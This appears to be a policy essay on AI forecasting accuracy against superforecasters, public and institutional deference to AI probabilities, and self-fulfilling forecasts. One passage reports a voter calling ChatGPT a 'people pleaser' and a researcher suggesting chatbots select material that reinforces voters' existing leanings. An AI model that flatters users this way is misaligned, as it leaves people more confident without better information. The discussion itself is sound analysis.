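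Seeing other people's opinions may not be enough. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), an undergraduate thesis, used data from 518 ordinary people who made forecasts about subjects such as climate and war. Each then saw forecasts and reasons from five supposed teammates, who either resembled one another or differed widely. The diverse opinions didn't improve accuracy, and people who saw similar ones felt warmer towards conservatives. Everyone in the study made forecasts, and the exercise took at most about 90 minutes, so it can't contradict the longer tournament. But it gives reason to doubt that an AI could produce the same benefit by listing arguments on both sides.

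Harford concedes that centrism isn't always a virtue and that a cure for tribalism that takes months won't reach many people. A voter who would never have entered a tournament loses no such benefit by asking an AI, and might learn something from the report that comes with the number. The analysts, officials and journalists who work through such questions now do have something to lose, because their skill depends partly on training. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that training made volunteers 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones in each year of a US intelligence tournament. A ministry that leaves all its forecasting to a machine may eventually have nobody who can tell when the machine's number looks wrong.

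### Keeping many judges

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment calls for forecasting by "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other." Mellers and colleagues describe some encouraging examples of combined forecasts. In two six-month tournaments on clinical trials for vaccines and other treatments, a method that combined human forecasts with a statistical model beat the model alone. For six American presidential elections, an average of polls, experts, models and markets was more accurate than any one of these types. But these examples predate today's AI forecasters, which leave people with less to add.

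The benefit of human-AI collaboration also seems to depend on the person. In a pilot that tested such collaboration against a real-money prediction market, Ming (2026) found that its value depended on a measurable kind of human skill (*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*). Having just any official work with the AI may therefore do little for accuracy, though it could still keep someone responsible for the result. A speaker in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* wanted predictive tools to help up to the point of decision, where human judgment and responsibility would take over.

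Democratic theory offers a different reason to keep many judges: they protect each other from mistakes. The classic version is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls from about 98% to 80%.

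Even if just 31 of 101 voters copy the AI and the other 70 judge for themselves, the majority is right only about 80% of the time. Whenever the AI is wrong, all 31 vote wrong with it, and the other 70 almost never outvote them.

The best argument against a single authority concerns what happens to the group when everybody follows the same advice. It holds even when each person would be right to defer, because the philosophers' case for deference concerns only one person's accuracy. Averages of probabilities have a similar problem, since Mellers and colleagues explain that forecasters who all look at identical information are in effect one forecaster.

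Condorcet's theorem can also count against the crowd. If a popular rumour leaves each of the 101 voters with a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and following the AI would be much more accurate. Real voters already share newspapers, parties and rumours, so their judgements aren't independent even without AI.

Forecasters do not need to work in isolation either. In the intelligence tournament, people who worked online in teams of roughly 10 to 15 beat those who worked alone in all four years, even though discussion gives team members more of the same information. Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan found in *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy* that the effect of diversity depended on group size. According to Chen's summary of their work, diversity helped groups of about 25 but hurt groups of about five. Discussion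 helps when people bring different evidence, and their evidence will differ less if they all began by asking the same AI.

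## How accurate AI forecasts are, and on which questions

Two ongoing competitions compare AI forecasters with the best human forecasters, and by December 2026 the two groups were about equally accurate in both. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses a human score from 2024. The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Most of the questions scored so far settled within months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Governments often want to know about rarer or more distant events, or about what a policy would change, and there is much less evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are on these questions.

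### Two near-ties

Every two weeks the institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, inflation figures and counts of riots. The rest are "market questions" from prediction platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two halves.

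In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the best AI systems, which came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. The superforecasters were ahead of all three systems, but if they and Cassi's system were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a lead at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%. The institute therefore describes the result as parity.

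ForecastBench reports accuracy as an index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the Brier score. The superforecasters' overall index is 68.9, so Harford compares them with someone who always gives a 68.9% probability to what then happens. The index isn't the share of questions they got right. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the example of someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't. That person is on the right side of 50% every time and scores 51.

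The square root can reward forecasters for exaggerating. On a single event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who honestly says 70% expects an index of 58, while one who says 100% expects 70. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded this when a reader raised it, but says its rankings aren't affected.

FutureEval is the fairer contest. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round of early 2026, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions and ten professional forecasters with strong records forecast 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see those forecasts or comments. Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their results on the questions the professionals didn't forecast, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared 99.

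If an event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right).$$

In the second quarter of 2025, bots scored on average about 20 points below professional forecasters, which is like saying 57% where the professionals say 70%. The deficit had been about 9 to 18 points in the previous three rounds, and it shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a deficit of 0.26 points, which is like saying 69.8% where the professionals say 70%. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The same p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could still be a little better.

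The bots that matched the professionals were a select group. A team of all 274 summer bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. An AI chosen for convenience may not forecast as well as the top ten bots.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competing companies, but he calls these exhibition results. Placings in an open contest depend a lot on who else enters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

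In November 2026 Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. Results from the two main competitions support "equal", at least for the best systems on short-range questions, but not yet "beat".

### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment's main complaint about ForecastBench is that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and have no questions in common with today's AI systems. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people forecast each question on average, while the company uses at least 16 for even its most basic commercial job.

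The institute compares forecasters who answered different questions by adjusting for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, sets out the arithmetic for market questions, where difficulty is measured by the market's own error. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Subtracting that margin from the market's average score across the whole pool, 0.0769, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596, or an index of 75.6. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a different set of questions, which gives it an index of 76.6.

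This method is sensible, but it assumes that beating the market by a given margin is equally hard on every set of questions. Dominus tested whether the mix of questions favoured the superforecasters and found almost no effect. But as harder questions entered the pool, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they hadn't made a forecast in two years. A reader comparing figures from different months could easily conclude, wrongly, that human forecasters had got worse.

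Good Judgment also criticised the lack of teamwork, which may matter too. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a finding that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, apparently meaning that their Brier scores were 23% lower. An improvement of that size would raise the superforecasters' overall index from 68.9 to about 72.7 and put them back in the lead. That adjustment is too large, because ForecastBench already uses the median of several people's forecasts, which captures part of the benefit of a group. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with a crowd's median.

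FutureEval best addresses the problems of the frozen human baseline and the lack of teams, because it uses current forecasts from professionals who can discuss the questions. These professionals still only tie with AI. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. Those results may also be hard to interpret. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI for research, so the new human score will partly reflect AI's help unless the rules forbid using it.

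Good Judgment also criticizes the questions themselves, citing two of the institute's examples of market questions: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these from sports or climate records, and they don't look much like the problems Good Judgment's clients bring. The results partly support this criticism. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. In FutureEval's spring round, the bots led by 3.5 points on numerical questions and trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions, though the samples were small.

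But easy access to data may matter less than it seems. De Neufville, who a year earlier thought language models couldn't compete on social and political questions, now believes that people often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, whereas a person might have guessed from general knowledge of the country. This advantage should also help with many obscure political questions, provided somebody has published the relevant records.

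### Copying the market

A more damaging objection is that several models simply copied market prices, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in October 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In the main contest, the institute shows each system the current market price along with each market question. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best AI system on the leaderboard, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, where the maximum is 1, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

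Dominus calculated that in August 2026, a forecaster who submitted the market price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for a few entries looking good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both do significantly better than the price if the test is applied only to them, which is reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand.

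The institute's basic models scored 51.5 without the market price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. These models had no search tools, so the leading systems would presumably do much better without a price, though nobody outside the companies knows how much better. Bastani and colleagues report that Cassi's final check against the market improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, when it trailed the superforecasters by 0.017. The human forecasters saw the same kind of prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

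A Financial Times test shows the same habit. It compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI matched the market, explaining that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and that the superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90%. But Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts, and the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions. The test is better evidence of how the AI made its forecasts than of who forecasts best.

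Copying a good prediction market is sensible for someone who only wants an accurate number, but it means that anyone who can move the market price can also move the AI's forecast. AI systems can also improve on the market, as Bridgewater found when its blend of AI and market forecasts beat the market alone. But most questions a health or defence ministry would ask have no market, and an AI's score on questions where it could see the market price is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on these.

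### What would happen if

A finance minister deciding on a tax cut needs at least a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a recession if the cut passes. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell these forecasts before there is good evidence that they are accurate. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested late-2025 AI systems and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether they were better or worse than an average smart person.

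Conditional forecasts are also slow to check, because each one can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, researchers need about 1,000 questions to score 100 forecasts.

The minister needs a causal forecast, which estimates the difference the tax cut would make. One approach is to build it from many conditional forecasts. In the earlier example of a party choosing its candidate, the socialist had a 90% chance of winning if nominated and the rival had 50%. Suppose either would win 90% of the time in an economic crisis and 40% of the time otherwise. The party nominates the socialist only in a crisis, so the socialist's chance if nominated is 90%. When the party nominates the rival, there is a crisis one time in five, so the rival's chance is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. If the AI forecasts crisis and calm separately, the 40-point gap disappears, which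 shows that the choice of candidate makes no difference to the chance of winning.

Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. Alexander says at least one company does something like this, and that nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the AI leaves out an important factor. It also requires estimates for cases that never occur. In the example, the party never nominates the socialist in calm times, so no election result can confirm the 40% estimate for that case.

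The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it made, which lets them score causal forecasts directly. Their results will be about a game with fixed rules. Alexander thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in the real world, but that is still a hope.

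### One per cent or three

When the stakes are high, a small error in a low probability can change which decision is right. Spending £20 million a year to prevent an epidemic that would cost £1 billion is worthwhile if the yearly risk is 3%, but not if it is 1%. A government that relies on an AI's estimate of 1% therefore needs to know that the true risk isn't 3%.

Checking whether an AI's 1% forecasts should have been 3% takes hundreds of outcomes. Suppose an AI gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events. On average, one will happen if the AI is right and three will if the true risk is 3%. A tester who concludes that the risk is 3% whenever two or more happen will be wrong 26% of the time if it is really 1% and 20% of the time if it is really 3%. With 500 events, the averages are 5 and 15, and raising the threshold to ten reduces the error rates to about 3% and 7%. Getting both below 5% takes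 slightly more than 500 events.

The human comparison on ForecastBench's market questions uses 57 outcomes. In small contests, the less accurate forecaster often wins, even on ordinary questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that a noticeably noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

Five hundred questions about disasters are hard to find, because the events have to be unrelated. A single pandemic could settle fifty questions about fifty countries at once, and a tester would learn little more from them than from one question. Unlikely everyday events are plentiful. ForecastBench has about 3,000 resolved market questions, and half of them had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, so researchers could already check whether AI systems' small probabilities are right on average.

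That would be useful, but good calibration on hopeless candidates may not extend to wars. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of human crowds' forecasts on about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds predicted, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, which gives some reason to worry.

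AI forecasts of distant events are hard to test. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of its questions that have resolved so far are short-range. By the time a ten-year forecast made in 2026 can be scored, the developer will have replaced the model many times. Researchers can measure how quickly accuracy falls between a week and a year ahead, and whether it falls faster for AI systems than for people, but extending those results to 2040 would be a guess.

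### Forecasting AI itself

Alexander says that top human forecasters and AI systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. AI had solved one by November. Repeated underestimates are hard to attribute to luck, although a single miss proves little. Alexander notes that some experts still don't think there is a problem.

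AI forecasting has also improved faster than some predicted. In a February 2026 survey discussed by Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the trend on their own benchmark and projected parity with superforecasters in May 2027. Four months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. Beating the score is harder than matching it, so the survey's answers could still turn out right, but the extrapolation put parity too late.

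One possible cause is a habit of expecting little change. Metaculus reminds its own bots in a standard prompt that the world mostly changes slowly and that good forecasters lean towards the status quo. This was sound advice in the spring round, when 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved "no". The same habit would produce forecasts that are too low in a field where the status quo lasts only a few months. A government planning for AI could therefore get poor forecasts from a system with an excellent general record.

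### A test of whether the skill carries over

Good Judgment has proposed a better contest, with questions from real decision-makers, various time horizons, regular updates and a public dashboard. Researchers would also need to test the same AI systems over the same months on both ordinary tournament questions and questions chosen by officials, to find out whether good benchmark scores justify trust on policy questions. They would compare the AI forecasts on both sets with forecasts from human teams and with historical base rates. The officials' questions should have no public market price for the AI systems to copy, and the forecasts should stay sealed until the outcomes are known, because a published forecast can change what happens.

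Randomised policy trials could supply the causal questions. For example, before a trial of a job-training scheme, each system would forecast employment for people with and without the training, and the trial would then measure the actual difference. For rare events, the organisers would need at least 500 low-probability questions spread over unrelated countries and years.

A high ForecastBench score would be a good reason to rely on AI systems for policy if the systems that do best on ordinary questions also do best on the officials' questions, stay calibrated and clearly beat the base rate. If the ranking changes completely, or the base rate does just as well, the score is a reason to trust the systems only on questions like those in the benchmark.

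Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a small public record of this kind. It lists probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd, and keeps resolved questions posted. The experts answered only six of the questions, and the forecasts date from different weeks, so the record can't show much by itself about which forecasts are more accurate. Forecasts of the results of policy trials could be checked within a year or two. Collecting five hundred independent cases in which a serious epidemic might occur would take far longer. Nuclear war offers no comparable set of cases, so a government would have to judge an AI's 1% estimate mainly by the reasoning behind it.

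## Whether people and institutions defer to the numbers

A bad estimate of the risk of nuclear war does little harm if officials ignore it. The danger from AI forecasts depends on how much people rely on them, and there is little direct evidence of how much they do. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 record how many people ask chatbots about politics, health and the news, but the published results don't show how many ask for a probability, or what they do with it. Experiments measure how far people shift their answers towards a machine's advice, but mostly on questions they have no strong feelings about.

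### What people ask chatbots

By February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Fewer use them for news. Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Only 1% preferred chatbots for news, and 65% never used them for it. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7%, though Press Gazette (2026) points out that use isn't rising in Britain or the United States. Pew also counted people who get news this way less than weekly, which may explain the difference.

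Many more people see AI answers in search results than in chatbots. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see such summaries at least sometimes. A forecast in a search summary would therefore reach far more people than one in a chat.

In mid-October 2026, 8% of U.S. adults were using AI chatbots for information about the midterm elections, according to a survey of 5,273 people (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In May, 15% of registered voters had planned to seek political information this way (Caucus AI, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). Among the October users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote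 for, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The reported purposes did not include finding out who would probably win.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson wanted facts and help applying his own values, neither of which requires a forecast. He also called ChatGPT a "people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select material that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, so that people end up more confident without having learned more. If chatbots skew probabilities in the same way, supporters of rival parties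 could each get a probability that favors their side. That would be a different problem from everyone deferring to the same forecast.

People can check facts much sooner than probabilities. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. The chatbots failed to identify the congressional district of an exact address 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. A voter can check the district on an official website in a minute, but can't look up whether a candidate's 70% chance of winning should have been 55%.

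Health questions are more common. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of American adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. But in a Pew survey cited by PBS, about 85% of adults got health information from health care providers, and only about 20% got it from chatbots at least sometimes. Some AI users presumably ask how likely a lump is to be cancer, or whether an epidemic will reach their town, but the polls don't count such questions separately. KFF also found that 69% of the monthly users were confident they could tell true health information from false in AI answers. That confidence wouldn't help them much with a probability, because they couldn't tell whether it was right just by looking at it.

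The Reuters Institute found that, among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. The last use comes closest to deference, because people are using the chatbot to decide which other sources to believe. The institute also found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, or use may build trust, and a single survey can't separate the two. The main gap is that the institute's list of uses doesn't include forecasts. AI companies could fill it by publishing how often users ask for the probability of a public event.

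### How far advice moves people

Psychologists measure reliance by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and then asking again. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 40%, sees a forecast of 70% and moves to 55% has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the forecast, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means deferring to it completely. Averages can mislead, because a group in which half the people copy the advice and half ignore it also has an average weight of 0.5.

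Two well-known lines of research seem to disagree about how readily people rely on algorithms. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, summarise the first, "algorithm aversion", as relying less on an algorithm after seeing it make errors. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that this happened even when people had also seen the algorithm beat a human forecaster. In 2018 they found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

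In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave the name "algorithm appreciation" to a preference for advice from algorithms. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and could revise their guesses after seeing advice. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people, although the advice was the same. But national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

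These findings are compatible if people start out fairly trusting and lose trust when they see a mistake. But people can easily see a mistake in a probability estimate where there isn't one. A well-calibrated forecaster that gives each of ten candidates a 90% chance of winning should expect one to lose, and that loss may hurt its reputation more than the nine wins help it. On obscure questions, people could keep trusting a forecaster whose estimates are poor, because hardly anyone notices the outcomes.

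In recent experiments, people relied partly on AI advice. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people make forecasts about a city's services. They gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a "personal AI" and 0.44 to advice from a human expert, a difference too small to mean much in a group that size. When they saw advice from both a personal AI and an employer's AI system, they gave their own first judgement only about a third of the weight. Two AI systems together may therefore dominate a decision even if people treat each one cautiously.

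*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 377 Americans estimated the chance that people in photographs were over 21. An AI then told them which answer was more likely, and they could revise their estimates. On average they moved only 7 percentage points towards the AI's answer. They barely moved when it confirmed a strong belief and moved further when it contradicted one. This is mildly reassuring about people's willingness to change their minds, but few people care much about a stranger's age, so the result may not apply to public questions they do care about. The AI also gave no probability, so the 7 points can't be converted into a measure of how much weight people gave its advice.

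### Forecasting with an AI's help

In an early trial in November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Some people could consult a GPT-4 assistant instructed to forecast well, and others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group and 28% lower with the biased one, though the difference between the two assistants could easily be chance. Without one question that strongly influenced the results, the good assistant did better than the biased one.

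The trial also gives some evidence that people didn't just copy the assistant's answers. When the researchers asked the biased assistant directly about the migrants, its answer was nearly six times the true figure. The people who used it were about as accurate on that question as the control group, so most of them can't have adopted an answer like that. But the assistant's replies varied, so it may have given some of them better figures. An absurd number of migrants is also much easier to spot than a 30% chance that should be 15%.

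Ming's pilot, which used live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, is closer to the situation this report is about. Of the 42 people who had AI help, 24 mostly adopted the AI's answer, so a majority deferred or came close to it. Ming reports that these 24 had a Brier score of 0.104, which is better than the 0.147 for people without AI but much worse than the 0.055 for the AI systems alone. Another nine people used the AI to check their own earlier guess and scored 0.317, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The remaining nine argued the question through with the AI and scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035.

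Ming sorted people into these groups after seeing how they worked, and two of the groups had only nine members, so the scores may reflect the people more than their methods. The share who copied is still striking, because the participants knew they were in a forecasting study and had teammates to talk to. A separate group of 30 people used a chatbot that asked questions and withheld its answers. They rated it 1 or 2 out of 10, which suggests that people who ask an AI for a forecast usually want the number.

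Deferring can also be the best choice. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had 346 experienced managers and three trained investors predict which projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would do best. The correlation between a human evaluator's ranking and the actual ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect. The best AI model reached 0.74, and neither crowds of people nor teams of people and AI beat it. A manager who knew in advance which model was best should have copied its ranking. A high weight on advice is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean that people are lazy or that they have correctly judged that the AI predicts better.

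### Which institutions use the numbers

CNN and CNBC have made deals to carry prediction market odds, the clearest case of institutions putting forecasts in front of the public. The deals show that editors find the odds useful or entertaining, but not that reporters rewrite their coverage to fit them or that viewers believe them. India's agriculture ministry went further by issuing AI-based probabilities for the monsoon on a very large scale. Bridgewater has built its own AI forecaster, but its published tests don't include how much money the firm stakes on the results.

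Most of the evidence on war forecasts comes from the people selling them. *Citigroup Inc. and Morgan Stanley Turn To Predictive War Models* (Prior, 2026) describes the Predictive War Index, a product from the consultancy Verisk Maplecroft that uses machine learning to estimate each country's chance of war over the next 12 months. The article quotes a Citigroup risk manager on the weaknesses of traditional models and Morgan Stanley on the need to rethink geopolitical risk. It documents no purchase by either bank, although its headline suggests that both have adopted such models.

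Verisk says the index would have given a 66% chance of war in Iran about six weeks before the war there began in February 2026. This figure comes from a back-test, in which the company ran the model on past data, and it could choose which war to advertise after seeing the result. Verisk also says another of its models correctly predicted six of seven government collapses since October 2023. Buyers would need to know how many governments it wrongly predicted would fall. If it flagged 60 countries, including those six, only one in ten of its warnings was right.

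The director of the RAND Forecasting Initiative told Prior that the initiative's AI model is designed to show policymakers how sanctions or diplomacy would change the probability of an event such as regime change. This doesn't establish that any policymaker has used the model to choose between the two. None of these cases shows a government changing a decision because of a language model's probability.

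### Why an unconvinced official may follow the number

An official can follow a forecast without believing it. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for an investor's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. If everybody consults the same AI forecaster, a health official's reputation is similarly safer if they follow the forecast and are wrong than if they reject it and are right.

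Suppose an emergency ward costs £2 million and would prevent £10 million of harm if an epidemic arrives. It is worth opening if the chance of an epidemic is above 20%. The standard AI forecast is 10%, but the official deciding whether to open the ward has heard worrying reports from local doctors and privately puts the chance at 30%. The public would be better off if she opened it.

Her own incentives may be quite different. Suppose she would get 5 units of blame for opening a ward that stays empty, and would normally get 20 for being caught unprepared. She would then open it if she thought the chance of an epidemic was above 5/25, or 20%, which is also the right threshold for the public. But if she can point to the AI's 10%, she might get only 2 units of blame for being caught unprepared. That makes inaction much safer for her, even if the forecast hasn't changed her view of the epidemic,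 and she would now open the ward only if she put the chance above 5/7, or about 71%.

These numbers are invented. The incentive can also benefit the public. If the AI's estimate is 30% and the official's superiors want to save money, the forecast gives her some protection from blame for opening the ward. The incentive does harm when she knows something the forecaster doesn't, because that is when her judgement is most valuable.

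The experiments on advice can't detect deference that comes from fear of blame, because their participants had no superiors to answer to and no careers to protect. An average weight of 0.4 among volunteers may therefore understate how closely officials would follow a standard forecast. A ministry could test for this deference by asking officials for anonymous estimates before they write their official ones. If the anonymous estimates vary widely and the official ones cluster around the AI's figure, fear of blame is probably part of the reason.

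### When people ignore the forecast

Some evidence, much of it anecdotal, also suggests that people reject forecasts they dislike. Alexander admired the AI systems he tested but still set aside their very low estimates for the AI treaty that his movement wanted. If an enthusiast does that, a party activist will probably do the same with a forecast of defeat. General distrust of chatbots also suggests that people may reject their forecasts. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024) reports that about four in ten Americans didn't trust election information from ChatGPT in early 2024, and the Reuters Institute found in 2026 that only 20% of people worldwide trusted news from chatbots.

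Officials may quote an AI forecast when it supports their plan and ignore it otherwise. To outsiders this can look like deference, because the forecast appears in the speeches and slides that justify the policy. A forecast had real influence if policy followed it even though it went against what the official was known to want.

### How to recognise a de facto authority

A source has become a de facto authority if people go to it first and change their plans when its estimates change. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes a Pew poll in which 36% of American adults said they would turn first to their preferred news organisation for a breaking story, and 1% to a chatbot. Pollsters could adapt the question to ask where people would look first to find out how likely a war or a recession is.

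Researchers could then measure the weight people give to the answer. Suppose two reputable AI forecasters put the chance of a recession at 60% and 70%. The researchers show each figure to a random half of a large sample and ask everyone for their own estimate. Both forecasts are real, so nobody has to see a made-up one. If the two halves' average estimates differ by 9 points, people are giving the AI a weight of 0.9. If they differ by 2 points, the weight is 0.2. Repeating the test every year would show whether deference was growing.

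Written records are better evidence of deference by institutions than surveys are. Auditors could count how many briefings give an AI probability with no second estimate beside it, and check whether staff have to justify departing from the figure but not agreeing with it. Insurance contracts and emergency plans that take effect at a certain AI probability would be stronger evidence still, because no one can weigh the number first.

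Model updates offer a natural experiment in whether people defer to AI forecasts. When a company replaces its model, the published chance of a war might fall from 70% to 60% on a day with no relevant news. If headlines, insurance premiums and ministry plans all shift within a few days, editors, insurers and officials are responding to the forecast rather than to events.

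## How publishing a forecast changes what it predicts

If insurers and ministries revise their plans whenever an AI raises its estimate of a war, the new plans can make the war more or less likely. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have studied both kinds for about a century. They have shown that a forecaster can often be accurate even though people react to the forecast, but that the most accurate forecast isn't always the one that serves the public best.

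### A rumour that breaks a bank

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated the idea with an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound. One Wednesday its president notices factory workers queueing at the counters, although their payday is Saturday. They have heard a rumour that the bank can't repay its depositors. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw too. The growing queue frightens more people into withdrawing, and within two days the bank really can't repay its depositors.

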